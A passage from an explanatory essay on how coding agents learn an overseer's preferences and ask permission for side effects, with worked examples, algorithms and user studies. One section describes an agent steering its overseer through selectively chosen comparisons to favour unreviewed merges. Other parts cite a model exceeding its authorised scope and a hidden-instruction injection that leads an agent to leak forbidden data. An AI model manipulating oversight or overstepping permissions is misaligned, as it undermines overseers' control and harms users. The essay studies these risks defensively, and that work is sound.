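| Rival's value | Between −2 and 8 points |

The overseer can accept the bundle, pick the rival, edit either one, or correct a predicted effect. The questioner then updates the model and shows the new recommendation. Before asking for the values of other bundles, the questioner should ask what the provisional one is worth, for the same reason that MLHCA uses a bridge bid.

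The display lists what the bundle leaves out because people may not notice omissions. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) trains assistants to predict how users will respond to their drafts. Its methods could use feedback to repair failing programs, but in writing tasks, a direct question revealed missing requirements faster than feedback on a long draft did. A provisional bundle should therefore supplement the other queries rather than replace them.

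The minimax-regret calculation in the previous section produced three recommendations in a row:

| What the questioner has just learned | Provisional bundle | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Every term except RM and MU | TMU | 2 |
| The MU term is −4 | TU | 5 |
| The RM term is 3 | TRM | 6 |

The first recommendation is worth no more than running the tests alone. If the agent had carried it out at once, it would have merged an unreviewed upgrade without a rollback script, and the overseer's next answer would have come too late to prevent this. The agent should therefore wait for the overseer to confirm the exact bundle. It could run the tests in the meantime, since all three bundles include them and, in this example, adding them always raises a bundle's value.

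### Learning from small improvements

In coactive learning, the system shows a complete solution and the person returns a better one, though not necessarily the best. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) give web search as an example in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*. If someone clicks on the second and fourth results, they would probably have preferred a list with those two at the top.

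Their algorithm, the Preference Perceptron, starts with every weight at zero. In each round it shows the solution with the highest score under the current weights, then updates them:

w(new) = w(old) + φ(corrected) − φ(shown)

φ turns a solution into a list of features. The pairwise model has ten, one for each behaviour and each pair, set to 1 if present in the bundle and 0 otherwise. If the system shows TMU and the overseer removes the merge, the weights for M, TM and MU each fall by 1. This is correct for M and MU but wrong for TM, whose true value is +7. The correction doesn't show which of the three terms made the bundle worse, so later corrections have to raise the weight for TM again.

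Shivaswamy and Joachims prove a limit on the average regret over N rounds:

average regret ≤ 2L‖w\*‖/(α√N) + (1/(αN))·Σ ξ

The true weights w\* must stay fixed, and the value of a solution must be a weighted sum of its features. L is the maximum length of a feature list as a vector, and ‖w\*‖ is the length of the true weights. α is the share of the possible improvement that a correction achieves. Removing M from TMU gains 3 points out of a possible 4, so its share is 75%. ξ is the shortfall in rounds where a correction falls short of α. The algorithm doesn't need to know α, and the person never gives a number.

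The proof compares the length of the learned weights with their inner product with the true weights. The solution shown always has the highest score under the current weights, so a correction can never push the weights further in the direction they already favour. Their length therefore grows no faster than 2L√N. Each correction also raises the inner product by exactly the value it adds. The total value added over N rounds is therefore at most 2L‖w\*‖√N, and dividing by αN gives the first term of the limit.

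Shivaswamy and Joachims also show that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√N rate in general, because each round may involve a feature that no earlier round has tested.

For the coding agent, L is √10 and ‖w\*‖ is √133, or about 11.5. Even with perfect corrections, the limit is 7.3 points after 100 rounds, which is more than the best bundle is worth, and it falls to 1 point only after 5,320 rounds. Actual regret may fall much faster, but the theorem guarantees little about a short session. It is more relevant to an agent that handles thousands of similar changes.

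A study of 16 students who answered questions using Google suggests that people make useful corrections. Shivaswamy and Joachims moved the results each student clicked to the top of the list, then compared the new list with the original using relevance rankings by five assessors. The new list was better for about 60% of the queries and worse for about 10%. Most of the rest were unchanged because the student had clicked nothing or only the top result. Some students had unknowingly received results in reverse order or with the top two swapped, but their clicks were still accurate. So people can still make useful corrections to a poor first proposal, at least when they can easily see better options further down the page.

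*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) applies the idea to robot movements and proves a similar limit when corrections are improvements only on average. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) applies it to language models and analyses learning from users' edits to a model's text.

### Choosing between complete solutions

Sometimes people can recognise a better solution but can't easily produce one. If company rules forbid many combinations of behaviours, the overseer's edits may keep breaking those rules. In such cases, Dragone, Teso and Passerini (2017), in *Constructive Preference Elicitation over Hybrid Combinatorial Spaces*, recommend asking for a choice between options. In constructive elicitation, the system builds each option by solving an optimisation problem, instead of taking it from a list.

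Their Choice Perceptron shows several solutions and asks the person to choose the best. It then adds the features of the chosen solution to the weights and subtracts the average features of the others, scaled by a step size. They prove that average regret again falls in proportion to 1/√N, apart from rounds whose options are uninformative. The proof allows the person to make mistakes but assumes they are more likely to choose a better option than a worse one. Regret here means the shortfall of the best option shown, so it can be low even if the option the system ranks highest is poor.

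In *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on people. The solution was an explanation of one step in a puzzle. In one of their Sudoku examples, an explanation that used eight filled cells and one rule was easier to follow than a shorter one that used four cells and three rules. The system learns how much each feature, such as the number of row rules, adds to the difficulty for a particular person.

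The original Choice Perceptron often showed two very similar explanations, or a pair in which one was better in every respect. Foschini and colleagues' version, MACHOP, requires the second explanation to beat the first on at least one feature. It also looks for differences in features that seem important or that earlier comparisons rarely tested. With simulated users who answered wrongly 10% of the time, MACHOP cut relative regret from 2.0 to 0.4 on Sudoku and from 3.8 to 0.9 on logic-grid puzzles. A relative regret of 1 means the explanation was twice as difficult for the user as the best one.

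Thirty people then used both methods on Sudoku. After 10, 30 and 50 comparisons, they chose between explanations built with the learned weights and a simple default, the explanation with the fewest cells and rules. The table shows how often they preferred each, and in the remaining cases they had no preference.

| Comparisons answered | MACHOP | Default | Choice Perceptron | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
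| 10 | 25.2% | 52.2% | 16.2% | 63.3% |
| 30 | 70.7% | 10.8% | 44.8% | 33.2% |
| 50 | 72.6% | 13.2% | 38.8% | 42.5% |

After ten answers, people still preferred the default recommendations to those based on what either method had learned about them. A system that stopped there would have made its recommendations worse by personalising them. The same could happen with an overseer, so the agent should keep to a safe default, such as running the tests and leaving the rest to a reviewer, until the overseer prefers the learned model's recommendations to the default.

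Each participant made about 400 choices over 45 to 90 minutes, including the evaluation. A poor explanation of a Sudoku step also harms nobody. Participants could judge the explanations on sight, but an overseer judging an unreviewed merge has to imagine what might happen later.

### How corrections go wrong

**Anchoring on the first proposal.** People may stay close to whatever they see first. The final bundle can depend on the starting point even without any such bias, if the overseer changes only one behaviour at a time:

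| Bundle shown | Value | Best single change | Value after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMU | 2 | Remove M, or add R | 5 |
| TRMU | 5 | Remove U | 6 |
| TU | 5 | None that helps | 5 |

An overseer who starts with TMU and removes the merge arrives at TU and stops, because no single change to TU raises its value. An overseer who instead adds the rollback script arrives at TRMU, and then at TRM. To test for anchoring, the questioner can start two sessions from different bundles and then ask the overseer to compare the two results. If the overseer picks TRM regardless of session order, they stopped at TU because they could make only one change at a time. If they pick whichever bundle they saw first, they are probably anchoring.

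Coactive learning doesn't solve this. If an overseer returns TU unchanged in every round, the regret stays at 1 point. This regret counts towards ξ, and the guarantee allows it to continue indefinitely.

**Accepting an adequate bundle.** TU is worth 5 points more than doing nothing, so a busy overseer may approve it without looking for a better one. Approval therefore shows only that the bundle is good enough. The questioner can follow up with one comparison against the nearest rival. It can also occasionally propose a bundle it knows to be worse, such as TMU after the overseer has valued both TMU and TU. An overseer who approves that too is not reading carefully. The agent must never carry out these test proposals.

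**Contradicting earlier answers.** If the overseer once preferred TRM to TU and now prefers TU, no valuation fits both answers. Dragone and colleagues point out that methods based on regret then break down, because the set of possible valuations is empty. Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization*, avoid this by finding the weights that make all the answers most likely under the logistic model of how people answer. Each step of the fitting uses this rule:

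w(new) = w(old) + η·(1 − P)·[φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)]

Here η is the step size and P is the probability that the current weights assign to the person's choice. If P is 98%, the weights move by 2% of a full step, but if it is 10%, they move by 90%. Two opposite answers cancel out, and the contradiction may go unnoticed unless the questioner keeps a record of answers that the fitted model predicts wrongly.

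An overseer's preferences may change after they see the consequences of a behaviour. For example, they may approve unreviewed merges until one breaks a customer's account. A real change affects several answers in the same way, whereas mistakes in answering usually scatter in both directions. If the overseer now gives lower values to TM, RM and TRM but not to TR or TU, their view of merging has changed.

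### Is a changed answer a mistake?

Suppose the overseer has valued TRM at 6 five times, then learns that the rollback script can't restore deleted data and values TRM at 4. The average of the six answers is about 5.7, so a questioner who treats the change as noise will still recommend TRM over TU, which the overseer values at 5. But the first five answers should no longer count, because the overseer gave them when they thought the script was better than it was.

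The latest answer can be worse than an earlier one, because the overseer may be tired, or upset about a rare accident that is poor evidence of how the next hundred merges will go. The questioner can show both answers, along with what the overseer knew each time, and ask which they stand by and why. If the overseer names a relevant fact they hadn't taken into account earlier, the new answer is a better judgement. If they can't explain the change and go back to the old answer, the new one was probably a slip. If they keep switching without learning anything new, they may have no settled preference, as Hausman believes of many survey respondents.

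A better judgement should also carry over to related bundles. An overseer who has learned that the script can't restore data should lower the value of RM as well as TRM. If they lower only the value of the bundle on the screen, the questioner should ask about the other bundle before changing the RM term.

Most learning methods don't make these distinctions. Foschini and colleagues assume that preferences stay the same from puzzle to puzzle, and the guarantee for the Preference Perceptron assumes fixed true weights. If the overseer has really changed their mind, the questioner should therefore restart learning for the affected terms.

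### When the system chooses what the overseer sees

A system can steer an overseer through its choice of comparisons, without saying anything false. Suppose an agent was trained to finish tasks quickly, and therefore favours merging without review. If it also picks the questions, it might ask the overseer to compare TMU with M, then with MU, then with RMU. The overseer picks TMU every time, because it is worth 2 and the others are worth −6, −11 and −7. The record then contains three honest votes for a bundle that includes an unreviewed merge, but the overseer never compared it with a bundle that leaves the merge out.

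Steering can also happen by accident. If a system shows only TU and bundles one change away from it, the overseer will correctly prefer TU or call it a tie every time, and TRM will never appear. This problem may have occurred in practice. Foschini and colleagues found that the Choice Perceptron did worse with people after 50 comparisons than after 30, and they suspect that it concentrated too much on its existing estimate of what those people liked. In their simulations, spreading the comparisons towards important and rarely tested features cut regret by about 40%.

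There is much less evidence about deliberate steering. Shivaswamy and Joachims assume that the system and the user have the same goal, and Huang and colleagues assume that bidders and their proxies communicate truthfully. Neither experiment shows what happens when the system would benefit from a particular answer.

One safeguard is to let the overseer propose bundles. In coactive learning, the system chooses one of the two options in each comparison and the person supplies the other, so an overseer can propose TRM even if the system never shows it. This works only if the overseer thinks of the bundle, which becomes less likely as the number of behaviours grows.

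The questioner can also choose some comparisons at random. If it compares TU with ten of the other 15 bundles, picked at random, there is a two-thirds chance that TRM will be among them. Random questions are a slow way to learn, as Zilberstein and colleagues' simulations showed, but they are a useful check. If the model predicts the answers to its own questions well but the random ones badly, its questions have given a misleading picture of the overseer's preferences.

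Twenty behaviours allow about a million bundles, so ten chosen at random would almost certainly miss the best one. Defresne and colleagues sort candidate solutions into groups with similar features, pick two groups at random, and show a promising candidate from each. They do this to avoid near-identical pairs, but it also makes it harder for a system to hide a whole type of solution. If one group contains the bundles with M and the other contains the bundles without it, the overseer may soon compare TRM with TU. The model still chooses the candidate from each group, so an agent with a stake in the result could show TMU instead of TRM.

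For that reason, a separate program or person should choose at least some of the questions and record the answers. This program or person should not use the agent's estimates of each bundle's value, because that would reintroduce the agent's bias. Before the overseer confirms a bundle, the program or person can also list the strongest rivals that the overseer has never compared with it. For TMU, that list would start with TRM and TU.

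## Asking which side effects an agent may cause

So far the overseer has judged how good a bundle is. In the middle of a task, an agent often needs to know only whether it may cause a particular side effect. The overseer can answer this kind of question, called a permission query, with yes or no instead of a value. The questioner still has to choose which effects to ask about, because almost everything an agent does changes something and no overseer wants to be asked about every change.

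Two papers treat this problem formally. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) is about finding the best single question to ask when the agent already has a safe way to do its task but might find a better one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the case where the agent does not yet have a safe way to do its task.

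### Free, locked and unknown features

Both papers describe the world as a list of features, such as whether a carpet is clean or where a box stands. The overseer considers each feature either free, meaning the agent may change it, or locked, meaning the agent may not change it. The agent knows the status of some features and treats the unknown ones as locked until the overseer says otherwise. This agent may take a long, needless detour, but it won't damage anything the overseer cares about if the list of features is complete.

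A policy is a plan for what to do in every situation, and a safely optimal policy is the best one that never changes a locked or unknown feature. Zhang and colleagues find it by linear programming. Let x(s, a) be the number of times the agent expects to take action a in state s, and r(s, a) the reward for doing so. The program is then:

maximise Σ x(s, a)·r(s, a), with x(s, a) = 0 in every state where a locked or unknown feature has changed

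Further constraints ensure that x describes something the agent could do. Each yes from the overseer removes some of the requirements that parts of x be zero, so it can raise the value of the best policy but never lower it. Permissions therefore satisfy free disposal when the agent always makes the best use of them.

### Which features are worth asking about

In the 2018 paper's main example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. It doesn't know whether it may dirty a carpet, move any of three boxes, or open either of two closed doors. The table lists the routes that matter, fastest first.

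| Route | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Across the carpet | Carpet |
| Past box 1 and through door 2 | Box 1, door 2 |
| Past box 2 and through door 2 | Box 2, door 2 |
| Around all the boxes and through door 2 | Door 2 |

These four are the dominating policies. A policy is dominating if it would be safely optimal for at least one possible set of answers from the overseer. A feature is relevant if at least one dominating policy changes it. Box 3 and door 3 are irrelevant because the robot would never do best by moving that box or opening that door, whatever the overseer says about the other features.

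To find the dominating policies, the algorithm first treats every unknown feature as free, which gives the carpet route. It then locks the carpet and plans again, which gives the route past box 1, and so on with larger sets of locked features. The four relevant features have 16 subsets, but the algorithm has to plan for only five of them. It can skip a subset if a policy it has already found would still be allowed and best. In the worst case, each additional relevant feature doubles the work, but irrelevant features add none.

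The table also shows the order in which to ask. If the carpet is free, the robot needs no other permission. If the carpet is locked, the boxes matter only if the robot may open door 2, since moving a box would otherwise lead it to a door it can't use. Once door 2 is free, the robot has a safe route, and permission to move a box would only make the trip faster.

The coding agent's permissions have the same structure. Suppose the agent knows it may run the tests and write the rollback script, but doesn't know whether it may merge without review or upgrade the dependencies.

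| Further permission | Best bundle | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | T or TR | 2 |
| Upgrade | TU or TRU | 5 |
| Merge | TRM | 6 |
| Both | TRM | 6 |

Both permissions are relevant, but the upgrade matters only if the overseer refuses the merge. So the agent should ask about merging first, and ask nothing more if the overseer agrees.

### The best single question about several features

In the 2018 paper, the agent may ask the overseer only one question, about up to k features. The overseer answers for each feature separately, for example by allowing the robot to move box 1 but not box 2. Zhang and colleagues choose the question by minimax regret, applied here to questions instead of bundles. A question's regret is how much better the agent could have done by asking a different question of the same size, and the chosen question is the one with the smallest worst-case regret.

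In the worst case, the features that some rival policy π needs are free and all the others are locked. The maximum regret of a question q is therefore:

MR(q) = max [V(π) − V(best policy that changes only free features and those in both q and π)]

The maximum runs over the dominating policies that change at most k unknown features. For the coding agent, let k be 1. If the agent asks about merging, the worst case is that the overseer refuses but would have allowed the upgrade, a loss of 5 − 2 = 3 points. If it asks about the upgrade, the worst case is that the overseer refuses but would have allowed the merge, a loss of 6 − 2 = 4 points. The question about merging has the smaller worst-case loss, so it is the minimax-regret question.

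With many features, there are too many possible questions to check each one. The 2018 algorithm, MMRQ-k, starts with one question, finds the policy that causes its maximum regret, and adds that policy's features to a pool. It then repeats this with other questions built from the pool until their worst-case policies add no new features. Zhang and colleagues prove that no question using features outside the pool can then do better.

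They also prove a rule for skipping questions. A new question can't have lower regret than an earlier one unless it covers at least one feature in the earlier question's worst case that the earlier question didn't cover. For example, if a robot has a long list of alternative routes, each over a different carpet and each slower than the last, then for k = 2 the algorithm can ignore every carpet after the third. But if the fastest route crosses all the carpets, the algorithm has to evaluate every pair of carpets.

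The strongest rival in their tests was a greedy heuristic that starts with the features of the most valuable policy and adds more if there is room. An example from Zhang and colleagues' slides shows how this can go wrong when k is 2:

| Route | Cost |
|---|---|
| Over carpets 1 and 2 | 0 |
| Over carpet 1 and around carpet 2 | 1 |
| Over carpet 3 | 10 |
| Over no carpet | 20 |

The greedy heuristic asks about carpets 1 and 2 because the best route crosses both. If the overseer refuses carpet 1, permission to cross carpet 2 is useless, and the robot takes the slowest route even though the overseer might have allowed it to cross carpet 3. The maximum regret is therefore 10, compared with 1 for asking about carpets 1 and 3, which comes from going around carpet 2.

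Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated trials on a 6-by-6 grid with 10 randomly placed carpets. The robot had to cross from one corner to the opposite corner. It received a random penalty between 0 and 1 for each bare cell it crossed and no penalty for walking on carpet. The left column and top row were always bare so that a safe route existed.

MMRQ-k matched exhaustive search wherever both were run, and took far less time. The greedy heuristic was faster still and did nearly as well when k was small, but it fell behind as k grew. The gap was widest when the robot could ask about four features and all 10 carpets were relevant. When k was close to the number of carpets, every method found a good question because the question could include almost all of them.

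### Finding a safe policy, or proving there is none

An agent may not know a safe way to do its task at the start. In the 2020 paper, the agent asks about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe policy that reaches the goal or proves that none exists. It starts with a probability that each unknown feature is free to change, and tries to keep the expected number of questions low.

To prove that no safe policy exists, the agent needs to find at least one locked feature in every dominating policy. To find a safe policy, it needs to find at least one free feature in every blocking set, meaning a minimal set of features that would rule out every policy if all of them were locked. Zhang and colleagues call these irreducible infeasible sets, a term from linear programming. Both tasks are set-cover problems, in which the aim is to cover every set on a list with as few elements as possible.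 Here, though, the agent can't choose which element covers a set, because that depends on the overseer's answer.

In their small example, one route to the switch changes features 1 and 2, and the other changes features 1 and 3. The blocking sets are {1} and {2, 3}. Feature 1 is free with probability 50%, and features 2 and 3 are each free with probability 60%.

If the agent asks about feature 1 first, a no ends the matter, because both routes need it. After a yes, the agent asks about feature 2, and it needs to ask about feature 3 only if feature 2 is locked. The expected number of questions is:

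1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7

A natural alternative is to pick the policy most likely to be safe and ask about its likeliest free feature, which here is 2 or 3. Suppose the agent starts with feature 2. It then always needs a second question, and it needs a third if feature 2 is locked but feature 3 is free:

2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 2.24

Asking about the shared feature first is better, even though the overseer is less likely to allow it, because a no makes further queries unnecessary and a yes covers one of the two blocking sets.

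Finding the exact best sequence of questions takes too long when there are many features. Zhang and colleagues prove that both checklists have adaptive submodularity, which means that the expected progress from a question never increases as other answers come in. Golovin and Krause had shown that, for problems with this property, always asking the question with the largest expected progress is close to optimal. This guarantee doesn't apply here because the agent doesn't know which checklist it will end up completing.

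The simpler of their two rules adds up the expected progress on both lists:

score = P(free) × (share of remaining blocking sets containing the feature) + P(locked) × (share of remaining policies containing the feature)

Feature 1 scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75, while features 2 and 3 each score 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the first query is about feature 1.

The first rule mistakenly starts with feature 1 even if that feature has a 90% chance of being free and the other two have a 10% chance each. It then needs 2.71 questions on average. Starting with feature 2 would take 2.09, because the most likely result is two refusals that block both routes. The second rule, the inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic, avoids this mistake. It estimates how many questions each checklist would still need, weights each estimate by the probability of that outcome, and picks the question expected to leave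 the lowest total.

The experiments again used a 6-by-6 grid, with random walls and 10 to 14 carpets, and ran 200 trials per setting. Both rules needed nearly as few questions as the exact optimal method, and the second came slightly closer but took a little more computation. With 14 carpets, the exact method took about 41 seconds per question. Simpler rules that worked on only one checklist did well when that checklist's outcome was likely. In a 10-by-10 grid with 40 carpets, the exact method was infeasible, so Zhang and colleagues compared the rules with an imaginary questioner who already knew all the answers. The second rule again came closest to this benchmark.

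### What these results assume

In both studies, a program took the place of the human overseer and always answered yes or no truthfully. The agent also knew exactly what each of its actions would change, which is a strong assumption for software. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports about coding agents and files, points out that a command to run a setup script looks routine but can start any code the script contains. An agent or overseer who doesn't know what the script does can't tell which features it would change.

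Both papers also assume that features are independent, so that permission to change one doesn't depend on the others. This assumption fails in the coding example, where a plain yes to merging without review would permit M and MU as well as TRM, and a plain no would rule out TRM. The agent could instead treat "merging after a full test run, with a rollback script" as a feature and ask about that. Zhang and colleagues discuss such conditions, for example leaving inner doors open only while outer doors are shut, but each condition adds features, and the amount of calculation grows quickly.

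Shortcuts in choosing questions do not make the agent less safe. A poor question may bring a less useful permission, but the agent still changes nothing without permission. A mistaken answer can make the agent less safe if the overseer wrongly says yes, because the agent then treats a locked feature as free. Wrongly saying no only makes the agent take a detour.

### Permission in the agents of 2026

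Most deployed agents don't plan their questions in this way. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. They found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could neither inspect nor control much. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that fell under a permission setting, and they found no way to approve such actions in advance. They also surveyed 21 research proposals, which mostly tried to reduce the user's effort but rarely let users change their permissions later, which the commercial products did allow.

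Claude Code originally prompted users by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Users can add standing rules that allow certain commands without a prompt. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands. Anthropic considers many of these rules almost as broad as having no prompts, since an agent allowed to run any Python program can do nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off entirely.

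In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it sorts actions:

| Action | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reading and searching files | Runs without a check |
| Commands under a narrow standing rule | Run without a check |
| Edits inside the project folder | Run without a check, because version control keeps a record |
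| Everything else | A second model, the classifier, allows or blocks it |

The classifier treats anything the agent chose to do by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. This resembles the rule that unknown counts as locked, except that a language model has to decide what the user's words cover. For example, asking the agent to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise it to delete the copies on a shared server. In a test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but counted something the user had said as consent to more than they meant.

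Knowing the limits of a permission doesn't guarantee that an agent will respect them. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026), OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

### What an approval tells the agent

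The 97% approval rate for single prompts in Claude Code doesn't alone show whether users are careless, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each session, it replaced one prompt's text with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

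Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in a practice environment where a mistake would have had no consequences for them. People may be more careful with their own code. The decline over a session is harder to explain by low stakes, since the stakes were equally low throughout, but fatigue would produce such a decline.

If real overseers are anything like these testers, an approval is very weak evidence that a request is safe. Suppose 1% of requests are dangerous, and the overseer refuses 13.6% of those and 3% of the harmless ones. After an approval, the chance that the request was dangerous is still about 0.9%. Zhang and colleagues' rule would nevertheless reclassify the feature from unknown to free after that approval.

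Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said the same. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%), even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much they used agents. Developers who read through the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review, though a survey can't show which caused which.

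Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. About 48% of those who answered the permission questions said they read requests carefully, and a third admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues conclude that designers should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. This matters for anyone who hopes to learn an overseer's values from a log of approvals, because a model fitted to such a log would represent the overseer as happy with nearly everything.

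Refusals are ambiguous too, because the overseer may object to the specific command or to the whole approach. If an overseer refuses to let the agent merge, the agent can't tell whether merging is locked or whether the overseer only wanted the tests to run first. If the prompt offered both answers, the overseer could tell the agent which one applies with a single click.

### Rules made in advance

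Standing rules should help, since people could think about each type of action once, before they get tired. Yan tested this idea in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant took 18 actions. Seven of these, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task.

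One group approved every action separately. For another, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest, including all seven that overstepped, to the participant. The last group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| | Approving each action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstepping actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
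| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time in seconds | 142.1 | 120.0 | 128.8 |

The people who set rules were the least protected. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision for later, and then approved two-thirds of the overstepping actions that came up. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, people approved 133 at the time and "allow" rules let through the other 15. "Never" rules blocked 31.

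In the earlier papers' terms, these participants left most features unknown, which may have been sensible because the categories were broad. Someone who wants the assistant to pay for an airport ride but not a lounge pass can't say so with one rule about spending. The breadth of the categories doesn't explain why these participants then approved more than the people who had no rules. Perhaps setting rules made them feel they had already been careful, but Yan compared whole designs and didn't isolate a cause. The difference from automatic review was also no longer reliable after correction for multiple tests, and Yan added some participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended.

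### Asking about several effects together

Asking about each action separately hides the interactions between actions that make bundles necessary. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a document leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, and nothing in the request looks wrong, but sending the file would share the raw rows, which the user had forbidden.

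Hossain and colleagues showed 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Four groups saw different amounts of information:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
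| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The last step only reorganised that information and might have made no difference. The adjusted estimate of its effect was a drop of 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a drop of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8. The statement also didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display. The better displays took twice as long to read as a short description, so an agent that used them for every action would probably tire people sooner.

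Asking less often would leave more time for each request. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) proposes grouping related operations into a single request with a clear scope and reusing the approval while its conditions hold, but lists this as an open challenge. Some systems already group requests. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the research system IsolateGPT groups several related actions into one decision, and the commercial coding agent Devin asks for approval of a plan and later of the finished code.

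There is still little evidence that grouping improves decisions. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions, but they may do so for reasons other than grouping. Hossain and colleagues changed how a request looked but not how many actions it covered. Salerno and colleagues cite a study whose 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points along the way instead of only at the end, but this concerns what people like more than how well they decide.

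A group of requests also needs the right form of answer. Zhang and colleagues' question about k features takes a separate yes or no for each, so the answers are precise but can't express a condition. Approval of a whole plan takes interactions into account, but someone who likes four steps out of five may approve the fifth along with them. For the coding agent, a better request would be "May I merge this change without review, if the full tests pass and I have written a rollback script?" The overseer can then judge TRM as a bundle. If the agent later wants to include an upgrade in the same merge, that is a different bundle and needs a new request, which should mention the merge the overseer has already approved.

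## Language models that interview overseers or answer for them

Even a well-designed request takes time to read, and an overseer may get dozens a day. A language model could reduce this work by acting as an interviewer or a proxy. An interviewer chooses or words the questions, and the overseer answers them. A proxy answers the questions itself, using the overseer's short written description of what they want. A proxy's mistakes are more serious because they are recorded as the overseer's own answers, while a poor question from an interviewer only wastes a minute of the overseer's time.

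### A proxy that answers from one paragraph

*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* tests a proxy for students choosing courses. Each student fills in the Course Match form and also writes one free-text description of what they want. A student might ask for morning labs, for example, or want to avoid two courses that cover the same material. The procedure then has four steps:

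1. The system trains ten monotone-value networks on the form. Where the ten disagree, the student's values are still uncertain.
2. It picks two schedules to compare with a method called double Thompson sampling, which draws a network at random, takes the schedule that network ranks highest, and repeats this with another random draw.
3. A language model answers the comparison by filling in a template. It lists the courses in each schedule and how much the student likes them, then the complements, then the substitutes, and only then chooses.
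4. The system retrains the networks on the answers, using a loss (a measure of error) that tolerates wrong ones.

After about 300 such answers, simulated students received schedules worth 19.3% more on average (±6.5 points) than those based on the form alone. The gain was 14.2% when students answered 20 comparisons themselves. Given the margin of error, the proxy's advantage isn't firmly established, but it required the student to write only one paragraph. In 26% of runs, the proxy gave the student a worse schedule than the form alone did.

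The researchers also changed one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Average gain over the form alone |
|---|---|
| Full method | 19.3% |
| Queries chosen at random | 9.9% |
| Ordinary loss | 8.3% |
| No step-by-step template | 3.3% |

Without the template, the proxy's accuracy fell from 72% to 60%, and the remaining gain could have been due to chance. The gain also shrank, to 3.9%, when the simulated students made about half as many mistakes on the form, and much milder ones. That gain could also have been due to chance.

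### Why beating a coin flip isn't enough

The study claims that the student's true valuation gives the lowest possible training loss as long as the proxy is right more than half the time, even if many of its answers are wrong.

The loss for one answer is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the proxy's answer and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The argument is easiest to follow with q = 1, when the loss is 1 − p. Let L be the loss if the proxy answers correctly. The loss if it answers wrongly is then 1 − L. If the proxy is wrong a share η of the time, the average loss is:

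(1 − η)·L + η·(1 − L) = (1 − 2η)·L + η

If η is below one half, anything that lowers L also lowers the average, so the wrong answers don't change which valuation is best. For smaller values of q, the two losses no longer add up to a constant, so the result holds only approximately.

A more serious problem is that the proof needs η to be the same for every comparison, and assumes it is because each comparison has only two possible answers. That means each comparison has only one wrong answer, but it doesn't make all comparisons equally hard.

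Suppose the coding agent's overseer writes a careful description but forgets to mention that a test run makes an unreviewed merge much safer. The proxy then answers as if the TM term were 0 instead of 7. Of the 120 possible pairs of bundles, the overseer has a real preference in 113, and the proxy gets 77% of these right if it guesses when it sees a tie. Its accuracy is therefore higher than that of the proxy in the study. But the errors all fall in one place:

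| Comparisons | Number | Proxy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
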